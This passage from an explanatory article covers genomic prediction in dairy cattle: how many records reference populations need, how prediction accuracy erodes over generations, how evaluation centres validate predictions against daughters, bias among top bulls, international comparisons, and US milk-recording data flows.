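At the higher heritability, a progeny test needs about 12 daughters to reach a reliability of one half, while a genomic prediction needs 20,000 cows in the reference population. For judging a particular bull, one of his daughters is therefore as useful as about 1,600 reference cows. But a reference cow's record also contributes to the prediction of every other animal in the breed.

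Early genomic predictions benefited from progeny-tested bulls. When the reference population consists of bulls, the reliability of each bull's daughter average replaces h² in the formula. For a bull with 80 daughters, that reliability is 0.87 for milk and 0.50 for fertility. By this measure, a tested bull provides as much information as about three recorded cows for milk and ten for fertility, and a laboratory has to genotype only the bull. About 6,900 such bulls would give genomic predictions for milk a reliability of 0.50. Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues print higher values for bull populations than their formula gives, such as 0.87 instead of 0.67 for 20,000 bulls with 19 daughters each.

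The formula is a rough guide. Boichard and colleagues note in their French review that competing formulas disagree, although all give reasonable orders of magnitude. This one also assumes that the markers capture every inherited difference, and it leaves out how closely the young bulls are related to the recorded cows, so its highest values are overestimates.

### What one more record is worth

Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues compared how many records progeny testing and genomic prediction need. They based the comparison on 450 young bulls a year, the number Australia was then testing genomically. Progeny testing these bulls with 80 daughters each takes 36,000 records and gives a reliability of 0.87 at a heritability of 0.30. Genomic prediction needs about 130,000 recorded cows to match that reliability, so progeny testing takes far fewer records for a single group of bulls.

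Progeny testing each further group of 450 bulls requires another 36,000 daughters, so testing four groups takes 144,000 records. Marker effects, by contrast, can be used to evaluate any number of bulls, and the reference population needs only what Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues call a minor update.

In the French review, Boichard and colleagues estimate that keeping predictions at their original reliability often requires adding new animals equal to about 20% of the reference population each generation. For a reference population of 130,000 cows, that is 26,000 per generation. With the 2.2-year generations of American Holsteins, that is about 12,000 a year, or a third of what the progeny test would use. For a wide range of traits, they recommend a similar number, about 10,000 new animals a year.

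The table also shows that the value of an extra record falls quickly as the population grows. At a heritability of 0.30, adding 1,000 cows to a population of 5,000 raises reliability by 0.03, but adding them to a population of 500,000 has almost no effect. The decline is slower when heritability is low, and beyond about 49,000 cows an extra record adds more reliability for fertility than for milk.

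Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues convert such gains into money by multiplying the extra genetic progress by the trait's economic value. Using their Australian values, one more fertility record is worth more than twice as much as one more milk record in a progeny test where every bull already has 50 daughters recorded for both traits. They suggest that such calculations could help set a price if breeders ever had to pay farmers for data.

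The formula has no term for the age of a record, so the table, taken literally, implies that a breed with 500,000 recorded cows could stop recording milk without loss. But Gonzalez-Recio and colleagues warn that a prolonged fall in new records would reduce reliability, even where the existing archive makes each new record seem to add almost nothing.

### Why an old archive loses its value

A marker is useful only while it remains associated with a gene that affects the trait. Recombination, the exchange of segments between a parent's two copies of a chromosome, gradually breaks this association, but very slowly if the marker and the gene are close together. On the standard cattle chip, neighbouring markers are about 60,000 DNA letters apart, so most genes are within 30,000 letters of a marker. Recombination separates a pair that close only about once in 3,000 transmissions from parent to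 calf.

This led to an early hope, described by Clark (2012), that accurate genomic predictions might persist for several generations, so that breeders could measure fewer animals in each. In practice, predictions lose accuracy much faster than recombination between close neighbours can explain.

*Erosion of estimated genomic breeding values with generations* (Boichard, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss to associations between markers and genes that are far apart, often on different chromosomes. Suppose a popular bull has a valuable milk gene on chromosome 5 and an unusual marker on chromosome 12. His daughters are more likely than other cows to carry both. Across the population, cows with the marker therefore give more milk, and the statistical model assigns part of the gene's effect to the marker. But calves inherit the two chromosomes independently, so the association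 halves with every generation.

Each of these distant associations is weak, but there are many of them. In the French Normande breed, only 1.9% of marker pairs on different chromosomes had a correlation stronger than 0.05, but that still leaves hundreds or thousands of markers associated with any given gene. Boichard and colleagues used the real genotypes of about 69,000 Normande cows and simulated genes on five chromosomes, so they knew the true effects. Distant associations accounted for between 6% and 25% of the variance in the predictions, and the share was larger when more genes affected the trait.

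They then estimated how much of a predicted difference would remain in the next generation. Their two methods gave 0.84 and 0.87, so the best candidates would be overrated by roughly 15% in their first prediction. The loss applies to the part of a prediction that distinguishes a calf from the average of his parents, provided the parents are in the reference population. In the earlier example, the parent average was +140 kg and Otto's prediction was +220 kg. If 85% of the difference remains, his prediction should be 140 + 0.85 × 80, or +208 kg. His brother Bruno, who was below the parent average, rises from +60 to +72 kg. The brothers keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from 160 kg to 136 kg.

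Reliability falls more when the parents have no records. Boichard and colleagues give an example in which 90% of a difference survives each generation and the genomic reliability within the reference population is 0.60. Accounting for this erosion lowers a calf's combined reliability from 0.67 to 0.60 if both parents have genotypes and records. If neither parent has records, as happens when breeders use very young animals, it lowers the reliability from 0.63 to 0.45.

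A drop in reliability from 0.60 to 0.45 lowers accuracy by about 13%, so any scheme that shortens the generation interval by more than 13% still produces faster genetic gain than waiting for progeny results. But the faster breeders turn over generations, the sooner their candidates become only distantly related to the recorded animals.

### Relatives, selection and changing farms

Markers also show which animals are related, so part of a genomic prediction reflects how an animal's relatives performed. Habier, Tetens and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*, isolated this effect in 3,863 progeny-tested German Holstein bulls. They predicted the results of some bulls from the records of others, the reference group, and varied how closely the two groups were related. In one version, the reference group included fathers, full brothers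 and half-brothers of the predicted bulls. In another it included half-brothers but no fathers or full brothers, and in the remaining two it had no relatives that close.

Accuracy fell as the relationships became more distant, for milk, fat and protein yield and for the cell count that indicates udder health. A shortage of records could not explain the drop, because the reference group always had about 2,096 bulls. Habier and colleagues concluded that future candidates might have less accurate predictions than early studies had reported, because those studies could draw on close relatives with progeny-test results. Such relatives become scarce once breeders select on genomic predictions alone. The Canadian Dairy Network (CDN, 2014) similarly warned farmers that without new proven bulls, each generation of young bulls would be less related to the bulls in the reference population.

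Selection also changes the population by making favoured versions of genes more common. Once every animal has the same version of a gene, that gene no longer explains any differences between them. Hidalgo (2021) studied a pig population under genomic selection and found that over ten years heritabilities had fallen by about 25% for fitness traits and 50% for growth traits. By the reliability formula, 20,000 records give a reliability of 0.50 when heritability is 0.30, but only 0.33 when it is 0.15. When heritability falls, a breed therefore needs more records to keep its predictions equally reliable.

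Farms change too, and a marker effect estimated under one kind of management or climate may be wrong under another. Predictions used far from where they were estimated provide some evidence of this. *Verification of Accuracy of Genomically Enhanced Predicted Transmitting Ability Techniques* (2025) compared American predictions with the first lactations of 986 Holsteins in Taiwan. Cows with higher predictions produced more, but the relationship between predicted and actual yield differed significantly between regions for fat, though not for milk. The study covered only 25 herds in nine regions, so it cannot separate the effects of climate from those of feeding or management. A change in how farms define or measure a trait raises a similar problem. For example, old mastitis records cannot show how markers affect the disease under a new, stricter definition.

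### How fast predictions decay

The clearest measurement of how accurate genomic predictions remain over generations comes from laying hens, which reproduce faster than cattle. In *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations*, Wolc, Arango and colleagues (2011) tracked 16 traits, including egg weight, shell colour and age at maturity, in a commercial line of brown-egg layers. They estimated marker effects from the early generations and tested the predictions on later ones, with about 300 birds in each test.

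Averaged over the traits, accuracy fell from 0.43 in the first generation after the recorded birds to 0.33 in the second, a loss of 23%. When Wolc and colleagues added records from the first generation and estimated the effects again, accuracy in the second was 0.49. Part of this improvement came from having more records, so the drop from 0.43 to 0.33 is the better measure of decay.

The first drop in accuracy was the largest, and the predictions remained useful even after five generations. By then, accuracy was still between 0.43 and 0.52 for the four traits that seemed to depend on the fewest genes, but only about 0.23 for the four that seemed to depend on the most. Predictions from pedigree alone lost accuracy faster, and for some traits they were useless after more than three generations.

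Accuracy has declined more slowly in pigs. In *Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values*, Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues (2021) studied commercial populations over nine generations. According to *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, they found that accuracy fell by 19% for growth and 41% for fitness traits between the first and ninth generations after training. In the hens, accuracy fell by more than 19% in one generation. A likely reason is that Wolc and colleagues started with only 777 genotyped birds, too few to estimate the lasting effects of nearby genes well, so their predictions depended more on family resemblance.

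Accuracy therefore decays at different rates in different populations. In both species, though, predictions tended to lose accuracy fastest for the traits that were already hardest to predict. In the hens, predictions were less persistent for traits with low heritability, so predictions of cow fertility, which also has low heritability, may decay quickly too.

No commercial programme would keep selecting without new records, but simulations can show what would happen if one did. In *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, accuracy fell rapidly and the simulated population eventually stopped improving. By then, selection was acting on noise. Unfavourable versions of genes had probably become permanent at more places in the genome, and inbreeding had reached alarming levels. Breeders in such a programme could still rank candidates, but the ranking would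 have little to do with merit.

One way to slow the decay would be to put the causal variants themselves on the chip, so that predictions rely less on nearby markers that can become separated from them. French breeders already add likely causal variants to their chip. How much this helps depends on how many of the important genes are known. *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction*, a livestock simulation, found that including the known variants did not help accuracy persist when they explained 5% of the genetic variation. When they explained 80%, accuracy declined more slowly under one of the statistical models tested, but not under the others.

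*Mixture models detect large effect QTL better than GBLUP* reports results for a trait with one gene of large effect. Seven generations after training, methods that gave most of the weight to a few markers still explained 10% of the variation in the trait, while methods that used all the markers explained 4%. Most dairy traits depend on many small effects, so breeders are far from the 80% case. Even with complete knowledge of the genes, predictions could still lose accuracy as farms change.

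### Old records against recent ones

If new records matter because they come from close relatives of the candidates, breeders should be able to discard very old ones with little loss of accuracy. Lourenco, Misztal and colleagues, in *Are Evaluations on Young Genotyped Dairy Bulls Benefiting from the Past Generations?*, tested this in American and Israeli Holsteins. They made predictions for young bulls using records up to 2007 for the American bulls and 2006 for the Israeli ones, then compared the predictions with the bulls' daughter results in 2011. They repeated this several times, removing more of the oldest records each time. The table gives the share of the variation in daughter results that the predictions explained, for an overall score of a cow's build in the American data and milk yield in the Israeli data.

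| Records used | 2,232 American bulls | 38 Israeli bulls with Israeli sires | 97 Israeli bulls with foreign sires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| From 1990 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| From 1995 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| From 2000 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

For the American bulls, almost four decades of records from before 1990 did not improve the predictions. Removing everything before 2000 made them somewhat worse, because only about seven years of data remained. Lourenco and colleagues concluded that two or three generations of records were enough, which at the time meant 12 to 17 years. If the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, a record's useful life has since become shorter, because three generations of American Holsteins now take less than seven years.

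The Israeli results suggest that the age of records matters less than how closely the recorded animals are related to the bulls being predicted. Old Israeli records helped predict bulls from Israeli families, but they made predictions worse for the sons of imported bulls, whose ancestors had few records in Israel. The groups were small, and the pattern was less consistent for the fat and protein content of milk.

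Results in other species are similar. *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens* reports that records from relatives more than four generations away did not improve predictions in hens. According to *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, *A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations* concluded that breeders must keep adding new genotypes and records but may not need to keep all the ancestral genotypes indefinitely. Recent records are therefore more useful than older ones, although the American results suggest that a breeder who kept only the newest would lose some accuracy.

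In France, the Montbéliarde and Normande breeds each had an ageing reference population of only about 3,000 bulls, and too few new bulls to renew it. In 2016 geneticists began adding genotyped cows with their own records. According to Boichard and colleagues' review, the cows soon contributed more to the accuracy of predictions than the bulls did. By the end of 2025, the Montbéliarde reference population included more than 400,000 cows with production records.

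Records from another breed come from very distant relatives, because the animals' common ancestors lived so many generations ago. Clark describes an early hope that predictions would work across breeds if the markers were dense enough. The French attempt with 777,000 markers failed, and France's only joint evaluation of two breeds combines the Holstein with a close relative, the Pie Rouge des Plaines. The records of hundreds of thousands of French Holsteins are therefore of no use for predicting a Vosgienne calf.

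### Could breeders have recorded fewer cows?

Genomic prediction still needs routine recording, although in the first years of genomic selection some farmers and geneticists expected it to make much of that recording unnecessary. CDN called this a common misconception in 2014 and compared it to falling asleep in a tractor because the tractor has satellite navigation. Wolc and colleagues had already said it was unrealistic to hope that breeders could estimate the marker effects once and then stop measuring traits that are expensive or difficult to record, and Schaeffer's plan had never depended on their doing so.

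The more modest idea that breeders could manage with fewer records has better support. In a simulation for the layer-chicken experiment, genomic selection with regular retraining met its targets with 82% fewer birds measured each year than under conventional selection. In *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements*, Jonas and de Koning (2015) still considered it an open question how much new information breeders would need. The answer depends heavily on the trait and the size of the breed.

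French figures can illustrate the range. At the end of 2025, the Holstein reference population included about 800,000 cows with production and fertility records, while the Vosgienne had about 3,700. Suppose both breeds continued to record cows every year, but only half as many, until their reference populations were half the size. The Vosgienne has an effective population size of about 30, which reduces q to 1,800 and makes prediction easier than its numbers suggest. The formula then gives these reliabilities, without allowing for erosion:

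| Breed and trait | Current number of cows | Half as many |
|---|---|---|
| Holstein, h² = 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Holstein, h² = 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Vosgienne, h² = 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Vosgienne, h² = 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The cut would barely affect the reliability of Holstein predictions for milk, but it would lower their reliability for fertility by 10 percentage points. It would be too large for Vosgienne breeders for either trait. It would also be too large for any trait that few farms record, even in a large breed.

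If recording stopped altogether, even a large archive would give little protection once the candidates were several generations away from it, because all its records would become less relevant together. Breeders would also have no new results to show how far the predictions had drifted. CDCB's *Building Better Genetics Through Better Data* gives both reasons when it tells farmers that evaluation centres still need phenotypes "to continually update, refine, and validate our predictions".

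## How do evaluation centres check predictions against daughters?

Since nobody can observe a bull's true breeding value, evaluation centres check his genomic prediction against the performance of his daughters. For a calf born today, that takes about five years, which is too long to wait every time a centre changes its method. Centres therefore usually test the current method on old data. They set aside their most recent records, use the rest to predict the breeding values of bulls that were young at the cutoff, and compare the predictions with the records they set aside.

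### The Interbull test

Mäntysaari, Liu and VanRaden (2010) made this procedure an international standard in *Interbull Validation Test for Genomic Evaluations*. They adapted it from an older Interbull check, which compared a bull's first daughter-based evaluation with a later one that included his second, larger group of daughters.

A national centre prepares two sets of data. The full set contains all its current records, and the reduced set leaves out the phenotypes from the last four years. The centre estimates marker effects from the reduced set alone, so it works with roughly the information it had four years ago.

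The test bulls have no recorded daughters in the reduced set and the equivalent of more than 20 in the full set. For each of them, the centre has an early prediction that owes nothing to his daughters. It also has a later average of his daughters' performance, corrected for herd, season and the merit of their mothers. It fits a straight line through these pairs of figures, giving more weight to bulls with more daughters:

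daughters' performance = b₀ + b₁ × early prediction

Both figures are on the scale of breeding values, as deviations from the breed average. The intercept, b₀, measures average bias and should be 0, and the slope, b₁, should be 1. The table gives the average result for bulls at three levels of prediction if both coefficients are right, if only the intercept is wrong, and if only the slope is wrong.

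| Early prediction | b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 | b₀ = −20, b₁ = 1 | b₀ = 0, b₁ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| +100 | +100 | +80 | +80 |
| +300 | +300 | +280 | +240 |

An intercept of −20 means the predictions are 20 too high for every young bull. This doesn't change how the young bulls rank against each other, but it makes them look better than they should beside proven bulls. A slope of 0.8 means the predictions exaggerate the differences between bulls. A bull predicted to be 100 above average turns out to be 80 above, and one predicted to be 300 above turns out to be 240 above, so the error is largest for the bulls that breeders most want to buy. A slope above 1 means the predictions understate the differences.

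Predictions can have the right intercept and slope and still give little information about individual bulls, so the centre also calculates R², the share of the variation in daughters' performance that the predictions explain. Chance differences among daughters limit how high R² can be, so the centre divides it by the average reliability of the daughter averages. For example, at a heritability of 0.30, the average of 80 daughters has a reliability of 0.87, so an R² of 0.60 corresponds to a reliability of 0.69 for the predictions. The centre can compare this with the reliability it publishes.

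The evaluation centre then repeats the calculation with predictions from pedigree and the same earlier records, without DNA. Mäntysaari and colleagues expect the genomic R² to be notably higher. If it is not, the genotypes add little to what breeders could already learn from the parents.

A slope passes if it is within two standard errors of its expected value. Small breeds have few test bulls and large standard errors, so the rule is lenient for them. A slope of 0.75 would pass with a standard error of 0.15, while a slope of 0.93 would fail with a standard error of 0.03. Interbull now accepts slopes between 0.9 and 1.1, according to *All-breed single-step genomic best linear unbiased predictor evaluations for fertility traits* (Tabet, Lourenco and colleagues, 2024).

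The test depends on keeping old and new records separate. Some centres cannot recalculate all their breeding values from the reduced set, and Mäntysaari and colleagues let them take the values of older bulls from the full set. But those values include information from four more years of daughters, so the test no longer measures the accuracy breeders would have had. Centres may also remove fewer than four years of records if removing all four would leave too small a reference population, provided more than 150 test bulls remain.

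Choosing bulls before the test can distort the result even when the prediction method is sound. If a centre has genotyped only the bulls with better daughter-based breeding values, the bulls with low predictions that remain in the test are mostly those whose daughters exceeded expectations, which makes the regression line too flat. In an example by Mäntysaari and colleagues, leaving out the lowest quarter of bulls lowers the expected slope from 1 to 0.77 and R² from 0.65 to 0.50. They advise centres to estimate how strongly the test bulls were selected and to compare the observed slope with the slope expected under that selection. Selecting calves on the genomic prediction itself narrows the range of predictions and so lowers R², but it does not in itself flatten the line.

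### What a country gains by passing

A country that passes the test can enter its young bulls in Interbull's international comparisons. Interbull's *2012 International Genomic Evaluation Summary* (2012) describes a pilot comparison with data from 11 countries that had passed for protein yield. The result also matters to other countries. If one country overestimates its young bulls, the international figures for their fathers rise too, and buyers elsewhere pay for merit that does not exist.

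A national centre must submit validation results when it first provides data for a breed and trait, when it makes a major change to its statistical model, and whenever more than two years have passed since its last validation (Palucci, Haugaard and Macedo, 2023, *Interbull new services*). The paper, from the Interbull Centre in Sweden, also describes test software expected in 2024. The software reports the test's statistical power when a result is inconclusive, so a centre evaluating a small breed can tell whether its predictions have passed a demanding test or whether it has too few bulls to detect a fault.

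Astruc, Baloche and Barillet (2014) object that Interbull's test does not check the genetic trend, the improvement in average merit from year to year, in *Genomic evaluation validation test proposed by Interbull is necessary but not sufficient*. The test also depends on continued recording. Vandenplas points out in a 2026 presentation to ICAR that such methods typically need many years of data and large numbers of well-proven bulls with daughters in many herds.

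### Comparing early estimates with late ones

In 2018 Legarra and Reverter introduced the LR (linear regression) method as an alternative. It also removes recent records, but it compares a bull's early prediction with his later estimated breeding value, whereas the Interbull test uses his daughters' average performance. The difference between the average early and late estimates measures bias, and the slope of late estimates on early ones should again be 1. The correlation between them shows how accurate the early estimates were relative to the late ones.

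Tabet and colleagues used the method to test a new way of predicting fertility in American cattle. They removed the records of calvings from 2019 onwards, then compared early and late estimates for 1,891 Holstein and 303 Jersey bulls that had no daughters in the early data and more than 100 in the late data. For daughter pregnancy rate in Holsteins, the correlation between early and late estimates was 0.90 using genomic predictions and 0.49 using pedigree alone. The slopes were 0.95 and 0.81.

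The LR method is convenient because nobody has to calculate a separate, corrected average of the daughters' records. That calculation is difficult for traits with low heritability and for animals in small herds. The weakness of the method is that both estimates come from the same model, and the late one still contains the early one. In simplified form,

late estimate = early estimate + w × (new evidence − early estimate)

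where w is the weight that the model gives to the new records. If the new evidence has a slope of b on the early prediction, the LR slope is 1 + w × (b − 1). Suppose the predictions exaggerate differences and b is 0.8. With w at 0.9 the LR slope is 0.82, which reveals the problem, but with w at 0.5 it is 0.90, which falls at the edge of Interbull's accepted range. If no new records arrived at all, the late estimates would equal the early ones and the slope would be a perfect 1.

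VanRaden developed a variant that reduces this problem. It divides the change in a bull's estimate by the reliability of the information that his new daughters added, then adds the result to his earlier estimate. If a bull falls from +100 to +90 and that reliability is 0.5, the value based on his new daughters is 100 − 10 / 0.5, or +80. Tabet and colleagues applied both the LR method and VanRaden's. For genomic predictions, the slopes from the two methods never differed by more than 0.03. For pedigree predictions of conception rate in Jersey cows, one version of their model had a slope of 0.76 by the LR method and 0.69 by VanRaden's.

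Neither method can reveal an error that the model repeats in both estimates. For example, the model may attribute the effects of better management to better genes both before and after the new daughters are added. Recorded performance is the stronger test because it does not include the bull's own prediction. It still depends partly on the model, since the centre has to correct the records for herd and season.

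Results also depend on which bulls a centre includes. Tabet and colleagues give slopes of about 1.0 for both fertility traits in Jerseys under the existing American system. They cite another analysis of similar data that found about 0.80. That analysis included bulls with fewer daughters and used information from abroad.

### Predictions that were right on average

Boichard and colleagues report that the last French progeny tests confirmed the genomic approach. Those tests used organised groups of daughters, whereas the British figures come from bulls that companies had already launched on the basis of their genomic predictions. FarmingUK reports that DairyCo, the British dairy farmers' levy body, analysed 3,001 young Holstein bulls. Their predictions on the national profit index averaged £100, with a reliability of 69%. Nearly two years later, when the bulls had daughters in milk, the average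 was £101 and the reliability was 81%. Across the main production, management and type traits, the earlier and later figures had an average correlation of 0.88.

That correlation is close to the 0.92 expected if both reliabilities are correct (the square root of 0.69 / 0.81). But this again compares early estimates with late ones, and just over half of the information behind the later figures, measured in daughter equivalents, was already in the first predictions. If the predictions had been £20 too high on average, the later average would have fallen by only about £8. The actual change of £1 is still good evidence that there was little average bias.

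The average prediction can be accurate even when the predictions for the best bulls are not. Suppose the slope had been 0.8. Bulls predicted to be £200 above the average would have turned out £160 above it, and bulls predicted to be £200 below it would have turned out £160 below. These errors would cancel out in the group average.

In Ireland, the evaluations of young genomic bulls fell moderately as they gained daughter records, but this made little difference to the choice of bulls. ICBF's *Proofs for bulls do change as they accumulate more data* compares the evaluations of 1,901 sires in spring 2015 and spring 2020. The young genomic bulls had no daughter records in 2015 and 282,000 by 2020. Their average on the national economic index fell by €30.3, compared with €9.6 for bulls that already had Irish daughters in 2015.

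The young bulls were still €157 ahead of the Irish daughter-proven group in 2020. The two changes imply that their lead in 2015 was about €178, so it shrank by around an eighth. Of the 20 highest bulls in 2020, 16 had been young genomic bulls five years earlier. A farmer who used a team of the young bulls would have done better than one who waited for daughter results, but would have gained somewhat less than the catalogue listed.

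### Overestimated bulls at the top

In Canada, the errors for the top bulls were much larger. *Assessing the bias in top GPA bulls* (Sargolzaei, Chesnais and Schenkel, 2012) compared genomic predictions recalculated for April 2008 with daughter-based evaluations from February 2012. It used Canada's lifetime profit index, in which the standard deviation of true breeding values is about 700 points. It also adjusted for the average change in bulls that were proven at both dates, so the falls below are in addition to that change.

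| Group | Number of bulls | Average prediction, 2008 | Average with daughters, 2012 | Change | R² within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test bulls | 1,312 | 924 | 624 | −300 | 0.36 |
| Top 100 by 2008 prediction | 100 | 1,957 | 1,335 | −622 | 0.00 |
| Top 100 by 2012 evaluation | 100 | 1,533 | 1,800 | +267 | 0.08 |

The top 100 by prediction lost more than twice as much as the average bull. Ordinary regression to the mean should not explain any of this fall. Extreme first measurements do tend to be followed by less extreme ones, but a breeding value should already allow for this because the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. A sound prediction of 1,957 should be too low as often as too high, even for a bull at the top of the list.

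The result depends on how the bulls are chosen. In the last row, the 100 bulls that turned out best had gained 267 points since their predictions. Anyone who looked up the old predictions of today's most successful bulls would conclude that genomic predictions were too low. Breeders have to choose bulls by their predictions, before they know how the bulls will turn out, so the second row describes the risk they took.

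An R² of zero within the top 100 means that the predictions could not rank those bulls against each other. Their predictions were close together, which makes any ranking difficult. The predictions did separate the top group from the rest. The top 100 ended up 711 points above the average of all the test bulls, which was about 69% of the predicted advantage of 1,033 points. A breeder could use the list to find a good group of bulls, but had no reason to pay more for the first than for the fiftieth.

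Sargolzaei and colleagues traced much of the problem to two causes, one of which was a step called deregression. This step converts a bull's published breeding value back into an approximation of his daughters' average performance, which then serves as his phenotype. It produced absurd figures for some influential bulls, turning Aerostar's breeding value of 574 kg of milk into a phenotype of almost 24,000 kg. When they used the published breeding values directly, the average fall in the top 100 shrank from 622 to 392 points.

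The other cause was a single popular bull, Shottle, whose high evaluation in 2008 was based on daughters abroad. His sons took 58 of the top 100 places. When Sargolzaei and colleagues also left Shottle's own record out of the estimation of marker effects, the fall shrank to 206 points. His inflated record had raised the estimated effects of the markers he carried, which in turn raised the predictions for his sons.

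They also criticised the Interbull test. The slope depends as much on the worst bulls as on the best, although nobody buys semen from the worst, and a straight line can hide an error that affects only one end of the range. They proposed also checking the average error for the 100 bulls with the highest predictions, which centres could easily calculate from data they already prepare for the test.

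Sargolzaei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in American data. In January 2010, 34 of 157 young bulls on the market had predictions above $600 for net merit. By April 2012, when all 157 had daughters in milk, only five were still above $600, and the average had fallen by $149.

American geneticists revised their method in April 2012, partly because slopes for a few traits had been lower than expected in validation tests. According to USDA, the revision reduced the net merit of the highest young Holsteins by about $20. That is small compared with the earlier fall of $149. The new predictions for individual traits correlated with the old ones at more than 0.998, so the revision corrected the scale but hardly changed the order of the bulls.

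### Checking heifers against their own milk

Heifers allow a broader test of predictions than bulls, because farmers milk many heifers even when their predictions are low. Each heifer also produces her own records, so nobody has to wait for her offspring.

*Validating genomic predictions for economic traits in purebred U.S. dairy heifers* (Toghiani, VanRaden and colleagues, 2024) compared the August 2021 predictions of 949,904 Holsteins and 125,275 Jerseys, born from 2019 onwards, with their first-lactation records as of August 2023 for up to 17 traits. For yield, lifespan, udder health, fertility and disease traits, genomic predictions outperformed the parent average by 33% to 142%. The results were less consistent for Ayrshires, Brown Swiss and Guernseys, which had far fewer genotyped heifers.

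American predictions express the half of a breeding value that an animal passes on, while a cow's own performance reflects all of it, so the expected slope of performance on prediction is 2. Most of the slopes Toghiani and colleagues found were higher, so real differences between heifers were usually larger than predicted. This is the opposite of the Canadian result for top bulls, and it suggests that overestimation in a small, intensely selected group need not extend to the whole population.

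A Nordic study compared predictions made before heifers were 14 months old with their later records, using 39,337 animals born in Denmark, Finland and Sweden between 2013 and 2015. In Holsteins, the correlation with later milk yield was 0.31 for the parent average and 0.45 for the genomic prediction. The heritability of yield was 0.43, so even perfectly known breeding values would have correlated with the cows' yields at only about 0.66. In Jerseys, the smallest group, genomic predictions were not significantly better than parent averages for mastitis, ease of calving or survival to a second calving.

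These heifers lived in the same countries as the cows whose records produced the predictions. A stricter test uses cows from other countries, as in the Taiwanese comparison described earlier.

### Comparing bulls between countries

A farmer in Ireland considering a Canadian bull needs to know how the bull's daughters would perform in Ireland. The first international comparisons used simple conversion formulas based on a few bulls with daughters in both the exporting and importing countries. According to *A quarter of a century*, a 2022 review of international evaluation, those bulls were a biased sample because they were highly selected and farmers in the importing country gave the bulls' daughters preferential treatment.

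Interbull's main method, multiple across country evaluation (MACE), combines the national evaluations of bulls and their relatives. It treats milk yield in Ireland and in Canada as separate traits with a genetic correlation below 1, partly because some genes matter more in one environment than in another. Countries also measure traits and process records differently.

Suppose the correlation between two countries is 0.85, and a bull's many daughters at home show that he is 2 standard deviations above average there. His expected value in the importing country is 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 standard deviations above average. The reliability of that estimate cannot rise above 0.85², or about 0.72, unless he also has daughters in the importing country. MACE performs this kind of calculation for all participating countries together and gives each bull a separate value on each country's scale, so a bull's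 rank can differ between countries.

All of this depends on national daughter records. Interbull does not record cows itself, and MACE starts from the breeding values that national centres calculate from their own countries' farm records. National centres then use the MACE results to fill gaps in their data. Switzerland began blending these results into its own evaluations in April 2025 (Esfandyari and Widmer, 2025). This is most useful for bulls with few Swiss daughters and many abroad.

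In 2009 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland agreed to share their reference populations in a consortium called EuroGenomics. The members exchange genotypes, but French geneticists derive the phenotypes of foreign bulls from Interbull's values, according to Boichard and colleagues. The genomic prediction for a French Holstein calf therefore depends partly on cows milked in other countries.

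Young bulls have no daughters in any country, so Interbull developed a separate comparison for them, called genomic MACE. The version it tested in 2012 starts from the difference between a bull's national genomic prediction and his parent average from MACE, which is what his own markers add to the prediction from his pedigree. Van Doormaal (2014), in *Understanding Interbull Evaluations*, reports that the service was to begin that year and would give Canadian farmers figures for nearly 4,000 foreign young bulls. Because these bulls have no daughters to check their national predictions against, the earlier validation test is the main protection against a country that overrates its bulls.

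Specialists now have doubts about ordinary MACE for Holsteins. The national evaluations that go into it have to exclude genomic information, because many countries feed the results back into their genomic evaluations and would otherwise count the same information twice. But without genomic data, a model assumes that the sons a company markets are a random sample of all the sons their parents could have had. That was reasonable under progeny testing, but companies now reject most calves on their genomic predictions, and the model has no record of the rejected brothers. Its evaluations of the bulls they kept are therefore biased, and MACE spreads the error to other countries.

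*A quarter of a century* calls this a concern for Holsteins, especially where companies select calves intensively, but describes MACE as still useful for other breeds. Palucci and colleagues say its role has already changed from comparing bulls to supplying national genomic evaluations with information about foreign bulls. An Interbull working group has studied the problem since 2018 and developed a revised model that accounts for the selection of calves, with a first pilot planned for late 2024. Meanwhile, Interbull's figures remain in use. LandbrugsInfo's *INTERBULL breeding values calculated December 2025* (2025) lists new values for daughter-proven bulls and for young genomic Holsteins.

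## Who records the cows now, and who pays?

Estimating marker effects and checking predictions both depend on farmers continuing to have their cows measured. In the United States, farmers do this voluntarily. They also pay for all the services that produce the data, according to *Data ownership, privacy, use, sharing and stewardship* by Dürr, the chief executive of CDCB.

### From a milk sample to a breeding value

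On test day, a technician samples a cow's milk and copies the farm's herd-management file, which lists events such as calvings and illnesses. The technician works for a dairy records provider, often a regional organisation owned by farmers, as Schmitt (2024) explains in *The data that makes better cows*. A certified laboratory then passes infrared light through the milk and calculates its fat, protein and lactose content from how much of the light the sample absorbs.

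The laboratory results and the herd file then go to one of four dairy records processing centres. Farms record the same events in different ways, so the centre converts everything to one format, checks for errors and merges the milk results with each cow's other data. The technician may visit only once a month, so a cow's yield for the whole lactation is partly an estimate. The factors used to calculate it are more than 30 years old, according to CDCB's *Activity Report* (2025). To update them, CDCB and its partners are sampling every milking on one day a week for 16 weeks, on 11 farms so far.

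The record leaves the processing centre only if the farmer agrees. Under the first of three permission codes, it stays there. Under the second, it goes to CDCB's national database, where researchers at the US Department of Agriculture can also use it. The third also allows the farm to authorise other recipients. A farm can therefore pay for milk recording without contributing to genetic evaluation.

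CDCB also needs to know the cow's identity, birth date and parents, and an error in any of these can make her record unusable. According to Schmitt, data that fail the quality checks are reported back to the farm. Breed associations supply pedigrees and scores for conformation (a cow's build). Genomic nominators, the organisations that submit animals for evaluation, supply genotypes. CDCB uses all this to calculate breeding values and returns them to the processing centre, which adds them to the farmer's reports or software.

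### Fewer recorded herds and more genotypes

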